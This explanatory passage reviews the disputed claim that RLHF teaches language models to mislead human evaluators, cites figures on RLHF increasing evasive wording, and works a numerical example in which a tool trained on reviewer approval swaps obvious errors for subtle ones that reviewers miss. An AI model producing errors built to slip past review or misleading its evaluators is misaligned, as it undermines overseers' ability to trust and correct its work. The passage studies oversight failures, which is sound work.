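These findings are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, they acknowledge that their evidence isn't comprehensive. They object mainly to how the models were trained, so the original experiment may still show that people are easily misled by a model optimised against a flawed reward, but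 it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper, gives some support to the broader concern. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it also made vague, evasive wording about 10% more common and empty rhetoric about 6% more common. Satisfaction and misleading language therefore rose together, but these figures don't measure how often reviewers catch misleading answers.

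### When a measured catch rate goes out of date

Training a model on reviewers' approval can lower the share of errors they catch, even if the model never learns to mislead anyone. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 fixes, of which 60 contain an obvious error and 40 a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and never reject a correct fix. The team then trains the tool on the reviewers' verdicts. The table shows two possible results, one where the tool stops making most of the obvious errors and one where it makes subtle errors in their place.

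| | Before training | Obvious errors removed | Obvious errors replaced by subtle ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes with an obvious error | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixes with a subtle error | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong fixes rejected | 58 | 13 | 18 |
| Catch rate | 58% | 26% | 18% |
| Wrong fixes accepted | 42 | 37 | 82 |
| True error rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Error rate estimated with the old catch rate | 10% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

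If training removes most of the obvious errors, the tool is better and fewer wrong fixes get through. But a team that still assumes its reviewers catch 58% of wrong fixes will estimate the error rate at 2.2% when it is 5%. If subtle errors replace the obvious ones, the tool is no better and nearly twice as many wrong fixes get through as before, yet the team's estimate falls from 10% to 3.1%. The acceptance rate rises above 98% in both cases, so the team can't tell from that rate which change has happened.

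A team therefore has to measure the catch rate again whenever it trains the tool on reviewers' approval, using wrong fixes from the new version. Seeded faults from the old version would include too many obvious errors that the tool no longer makes. Outcome audits would help find the subtle errors, provided the team keeps some of the results out of later training, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks.
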